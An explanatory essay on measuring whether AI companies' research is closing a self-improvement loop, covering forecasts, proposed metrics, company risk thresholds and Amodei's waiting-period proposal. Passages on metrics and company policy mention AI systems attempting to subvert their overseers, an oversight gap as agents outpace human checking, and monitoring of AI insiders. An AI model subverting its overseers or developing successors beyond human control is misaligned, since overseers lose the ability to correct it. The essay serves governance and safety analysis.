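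The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of adoption matters most, and that adopting AI will take decades. After someone invents a method, companies have to build products with it, and workers and institutions have to change how they operate. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work to suit the motors.

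This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research. An AI company can use its own improvements at once, its staff know the technology better than anyone, and competition gives them a strong reason to reorganise their work around it. Slow adoption would weaken the revenue loop, since fewer customers would be paying for the next generation of chips, but the software loop could continue on the chips a company already has.

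Chan and colleagues accept that much of the argument applies to what comes afterwards. They write that even AI that is better than people at nearly everything may not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most workplaces during the same years that the AI Futures Project was right about the AI companies.

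### A nearer date is not the same as a faster take-off

Davidson (2026) separates the timing of full automation from the chance of an intelligence explosion more carefully than most people who revised their forecasts. In *Updates from METR report*, he argues that METR's report should strongly shift people's views on when AI will fully automate AI research, because AI already speeds up research more than he expected and is also improving faster. He thinks it should only moderately raise their probability of an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires the feedback loop of AI improving AI to be strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of compute.

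Davidson divides the loop into three stages and says how much he has changed his mind about each. In the first, a higher ECI score gives a company more research labour. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI recently brought a large rise in labour.

In the second stage, more labour has to produce more total research effort, which may not happen if experiments are short of compute. Davidson made only a minor change here. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running into that limit, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Of the ceilings discussed earlier, one of about twofold now looks wrong, but one of 30-fold is as plausible as before. Davidson had always thought that the limits most likely to matter were ones a company reaches later. He also notes that many new algorithms may work only at ever larger training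 scales.

In the third stage, more research effort has to raise the ECI. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should instead raise their estimate of how much each unit of effort raises the ECI. Progress did get faster, so if AI didn't supply more labour, each unit of effort must have achieved more, as happened when reinforcement learning began to work well.

This leaves out the possibility, raised in the previous section, that extra compute for experiments caused much of the speed-up. If so, neither stage needs to be stronger than people thought.

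Davidson's distinction also applies to the revisions after METR's report, since most of them concern dates. Lifland's three-year change, for example, does not determine how long AI will take to get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence. However, a model in which strong feedback causes the early speed-up will usually predict strong feedback later as well.

### What a pause does to a forecast

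Nearly all these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody stops to check whether the AI is safe or legal. But several of the forecasters are calling for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If companies or governments listen, AI will reach the milestones later than forecast, even if the forecasters were right about the loop.

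In the first table, a company whose pace rises by 50% with each year's worth of progress reaches the milestone in 14 months. If it pauses for six months on the way, it takes 20 months. That is close to the 21 months it would need without a pause if the pace rose by only 10%, so anyone who looks only at the date will conclude that the loop is about that weak. But once the company resumes work at full speed, the next four years' worth of progress will take about 3 months, compared with 14 months if the pace rose by 10%.

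A shorter interruption can mislead in the same way. A company that works at twice its old pace but stops for three months in a year makes one and a half years' worth of progress, so its average pace for the year appears to have risen by half instead of doubling. Pauses can also be partial. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed compute to other models, so research on the most capable systems slowed while the company's chips stayed in use. Testing a forecast after such an interruption would require leaving out the lost time and comparing the pace before and after the pause, allowing for any chips and ideas the company accumulated in between.

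## Measurements that would show the loop is closing

Testing the feedback loop requires measurements from inside an AI company's research, because a forecast date can turn out right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI improving AI.

The loop is closing if each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, after allowing for growth in staff and compute. Suppose two companies each double algorithmic efficiency with every generation of models. One company takes 12 months for the first doubling, using 100 units of people and chips a month, and 8 months for the next, using 200 units a month. The second doubling is faster but takes 1,600 units, compared with 1,200 for the first, so the extra speed came from using more people and chips. The other company uses 100 units a month throughout and takes 12 months, then 10. Its second doubling takes only 1,000 units, even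 though the easiest improvements have already been made. Its research has become more productive, and AI may be the reason.

Fast progress alone is therefore weak evidence that the loop is closing. Even the second company might have saved its two months through a training method that people discovered. To find out, someone has to examine the steps between one model and the next.

### Gain, survival, delay and difficulty

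*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper from September, divides the loop into four quantities:

- the recursive gain, which is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity;
- the share of that gain that survives the development process and reaches a tested successor;
- the delay before an improvement in capability comes back as faster research;
- frontier hardness, which is how much harder further improvement gets as capability rises.

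Suppose a new model could make research 40% more productive, but the company realises only half of that gain, or 20%, because many of the model's ideas fail when tested on larger models. If the next improvement is also 30% harder to find, research slows by about 8%. If the company instead realises 80% of the potential gain, productivity rises by 32% and research speeds up slightly. The model is equally good in both cases, but in the second the company is better at getting the model's work into its successor.

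The delay between rounds of improvement determines how soon anyone would notice research speeding up. If each round makes research 10% faster after allowing for rising difficulty, then after two years research would be 21% faster with annual rounds and more than twice as fast with quarterly rounds.

Existing figures most often leave out the surviving share, which is the share of results that pass evaluation and reach the next model. If that share is low, even a highly autonomous process can contribute little. Counts of merged code and agent-hours measure activity near the start of the process. A company could instead list the changes in each new model's final training recipe and trace where each one came from.

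### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a long list of metrics covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people still understand and control the work. It proposes them because existing data come mostly from benchmarks, which focus on software engineering and largely leave out choosing which ideas to pursue.

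One metric is the capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to things like compute instead of people. If a company spends $1 billion on salaries and $2 billion on compute, its capital share is 67%. If it spends $5 billion on compute the next year and the same amount on salaries, the share rises to 83%. The rise could mean that agents are taking over the research, or just that the company is training larger models. The capital share is much more useful alongside another metric on the list, the distribution of compute, which would show how much compute goes to running agents, to experiments and to training.

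The list also includes the number of researchers and how they spend their time. The loop could close without headcount falling, though a fall would be striking if progress continued. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost, and they note that companies might still employ people at that point. Time records would show the change earlier than headcount. If researchers stop debugging and directing agents but spend the hours they save checking the agents' work, people are still a bottleneck.

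Similarly, human intervention may fall because agents have improved or because people have stopped checking the agents' work. People at OpenAI had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and a fall to 20% could have either cause. Suppose an audit of 100 random tasks used to find 5 faults that everyone had missed. If it still finds 5 after the fall, the agents have probably improved, but if it finds 25, much of the apparent autonomy is due to people neglecting to check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose such retrospectives on how well oversight works, though they rank them among the most laborious of their metrics.

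They also want companies to track which important decisions AI makes, what it has permission to do, and any attempts it makes to subvert its overseers. These metrics concern safety more than speed. Automation can widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find its errors. Automation can also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them more continuously than human staff would accept.

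Cunningham and colleagues ask for data to fill the largest gaps in their model. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances.

A company could report the first of these without revealing its methods, by publishing how much less training it takes each year to reach a fixed standard. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so a useful series would need harder targets too.

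AI's share of technical advances is more informative than its share of code, but counting advances could mislead. AI might supply 30 of the 40 changes in a training recipe but only a tenth of the improvement, if people supplied the most important change. A company can estimate each change's contribution by training smaller models with and without it, though this can misjudge changes that only work together or only help at full size.

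The strongest sign of this kind would be an AI agent improving a core training method without human help. The agent would have to choose the problem, find an improvement and test it, and the company would have to keep the improvement in the recipe for its next main model. METR found that AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people. A single unaided improvement would show that AI can make one. If such improvements made up a rising share of the total gain over several model generations, that would be evidence that the loop is closing.

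### If compute stops growing so fast

A slowdown in compute growth would provide a test that no company has to arrange. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of power or capital, or slower economic growth, may cause such a slowdown.

Suppose larger training runs and better algorithms each account for half of a company's progress, and its training compute starts doubling every year instead of quadrupling. On a log scale, the contribution from compute halves, so progress should slow by a quarter. If progress doesn't slow, algorithms must be improving 1.5 times as fast as before. That would be good evidence of a stronger loop, especially if the company also had fewer new chips for experiments.

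But the result could be a false alarm for a year or so. Models released after the slowdown would still benefit from experiments the company ran before it, and the company could move chips from serving customers to research.

These are the readings that would count most for and against closure:

| Indicator | Link it tests | Reading for closure | Reading against | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
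| People and compute used per doubling of efficiency | Whole loop | Falls over several generations | Keeps rising | People find a new training method |
| Progress when compute growth slows | Dependence on outside inputs | Pace holds for well over a year | Pace falls with compute | Earlier experiments still pay off |
| Rise in research productivity per ECI point | Capability to research | At least about 15% | Stays near 9% | Staff overestimate AI's help |
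| Human intervention on tasks of fixed difficulty | Capability to research | Falls, with no more hidden faults | Stays level | People stop checking |
| Gain from unaided AI changes to core training methods | Research to successor | Large and rising share of total | Changes are minor or don't survive | Logs omit human guidance |
| Time from one model to an equally large next step | Delay | Shortens with inputs fixed | Stays the same | Company releases smaller steps more often |
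| Capital share of research spending | Replacement of people | Rises because agents do more research | Rises only through training runs | Company buys chips ahead of need |

No single measurement in the table is conclusive. The first comes closest to the definition of closure, but it takes the longest because establishing a trend requires data from at least three or four generations.

### Comparisons that could isolate the cause

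A company could measure AI's effect more directly by randomly assigning its newest model to ten teams and a model that scores 10 ECI points lower to ten others, with the same compute for every team. If each ECI point makes research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, the teams with the newer model should produce about 2.4 times as much as the others. If each point adds the 15% that their threshold requires, those teams should produce about 4 times as much.

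Twenty teams would probably be enough to distinguish these results if team output typically varies by about 40%. With a model only one point release older, the company would need hundreds of teams. The older model therefore has to be a lot worse, which would slow the teams using it at a company whose competitors are only months behind.

Several things would bias the result:

- Teams with the older model would still use code and ideas that other teams had produced with the newer one, which would make the newer model look less useful than it is.
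- People who have built their habits around the newer model would lose time adjusting, which would make it look more useful, especially in the first few weeks.
- Researchers might postpone the tasks that suit the newer model, much as the programmers in METR's second trial held tasks back.
- A few discoveries may account for most of the value of research, so the average of ten teams could depend on one lucky result.

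The company could also give teams different amounts of compute within the same trial, similar to the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose. If the newer model's advantage shrinks sharply for teams with little compute, a fixed stock of chips will probably weaken the loop as models improve. But teams with less compute may choose different projects, and their discoveries may not work at full scale.

Companies already create rougher comparisons whenever they give a new model to some staff before others. The early users are rarely a random sample, though, because companies tend to start with the teams that will benefit most. Choosing the order by lottery would remove this problem with almost no extra effort.

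### The companies' own thresholds

Zinner explains that Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

The second route also requires Anthropic to compare the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. These conditions make the threshold a fairly good test of whether the loop is closing, and a better one than a doubling of benchmark progress.

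In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it said that it might soon meet the threshold and admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, partly because of models it had yet to build. The policy allowed this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

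People with access to much the same evidence have disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August risk report was just below a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Zvi reports that Cotra, who read METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thought by November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

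The estimates were so close to 2 and so uncertain that nobody could have dated the crossing to within a few months. Letting expectations count is a sensible answer to that problem, but outsiders can't check the determination because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

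The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it makes a generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 was the company's own goal, separate from these levels. But an agent that does a few days' research under direction sounds close to "High" if every researcher can use it.

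Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also separates acceleration from automation. Google reaches one level when AI substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, and another when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", but this is too vague to show whether Google has reached either level.

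A company whose pace had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google's acceleration level, but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard for "Critical". So if the three companies report different statuses, the reason may be that their definitions differ.

### How long a response takes

Evidence that arrives after an acceleration is much less useful if institutions respond slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

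Suppose AI makes research 1.7 times as fast today, and the excess over 1, now 0.7, doubles every six months. Benchmark scores take four months to reflect the change, analysts need another four to be confident, and a government needs eight more to introduce a rule. The rule takes effect after 16 months, when AI makes research about 5.4 times as fast. If time records and intervention rates let analysts reach the same confidence within two months, the rule takes effect after ten months, when the figure is about 3.2.

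Early indicators also cause more false alarms, so they are best used to trigger steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as measuring more often or giving evaluators wider access. A company that waits for proof before taking even these steps may still be arranging them when the acceleration is well under way.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that AI development should slow down but not stop. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced AI. He defines full recursive self-improvement as a model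 building its successor without any human involvement, which he thinks AI can't do yet but may soon be able to do.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. His pacing proposal goes further and would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching progress in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

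Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

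A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This may slow capabilities progress more than the six weeks do. Anyone who later measures the loop at Anthropic will have to account for both changes, or they will mistake a slowdown caused by less human research for a weaker loop.

The most concrete objection is that the waiting period would achieve too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest take-off model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had written in September of the value of gaining "an extra year or two". The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

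If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 48 with the new one, so the 60-day wait delays research by 12 days per generation. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when the loop is strongest, which is what Amodei wants from something he compares to a reactor's control rod. It would also give people 60 days to study each model before it helps to build another, and that may matter more than the delay.

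*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right about how long alignment will take, a domestic waiting period of a few months would not be enough. Amodei's plan depends on safety research needing far less time, but his essay gives little argument for this.

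Others doubt that anyone can check Anthropic's commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. That disclosure is evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it doesn't let outsiders verify the dates.

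Embedded evaluators could check both commitments from the company's logs. Zvi Mowshowitz supports them but says companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that companies could easily satisfy audits and risk reports on paper. Brivael Le Pogam, a technology founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries instead that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that large companies would shape the rules to keep others out. An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely would have a lot of power, so its criteria would need to be public.

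Anthropic's business plan also gives it a strong reason to limit how much it slows down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of that plan, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally, but the delay and the 14-day rule show that it will to some extent.

The waiting rule could also help measure the loop. Safety teams may use a new model at once, while capability teams have to wait, so Anthropic could compare how each group's output changes during and after the wait. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the two groups do different work and capability researchers may save up tasks until they get access. The fourteen-day wait is also much shorter than many experiments. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give a much clearer result, especially if the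 company let a random sample of capability teams use the model early.
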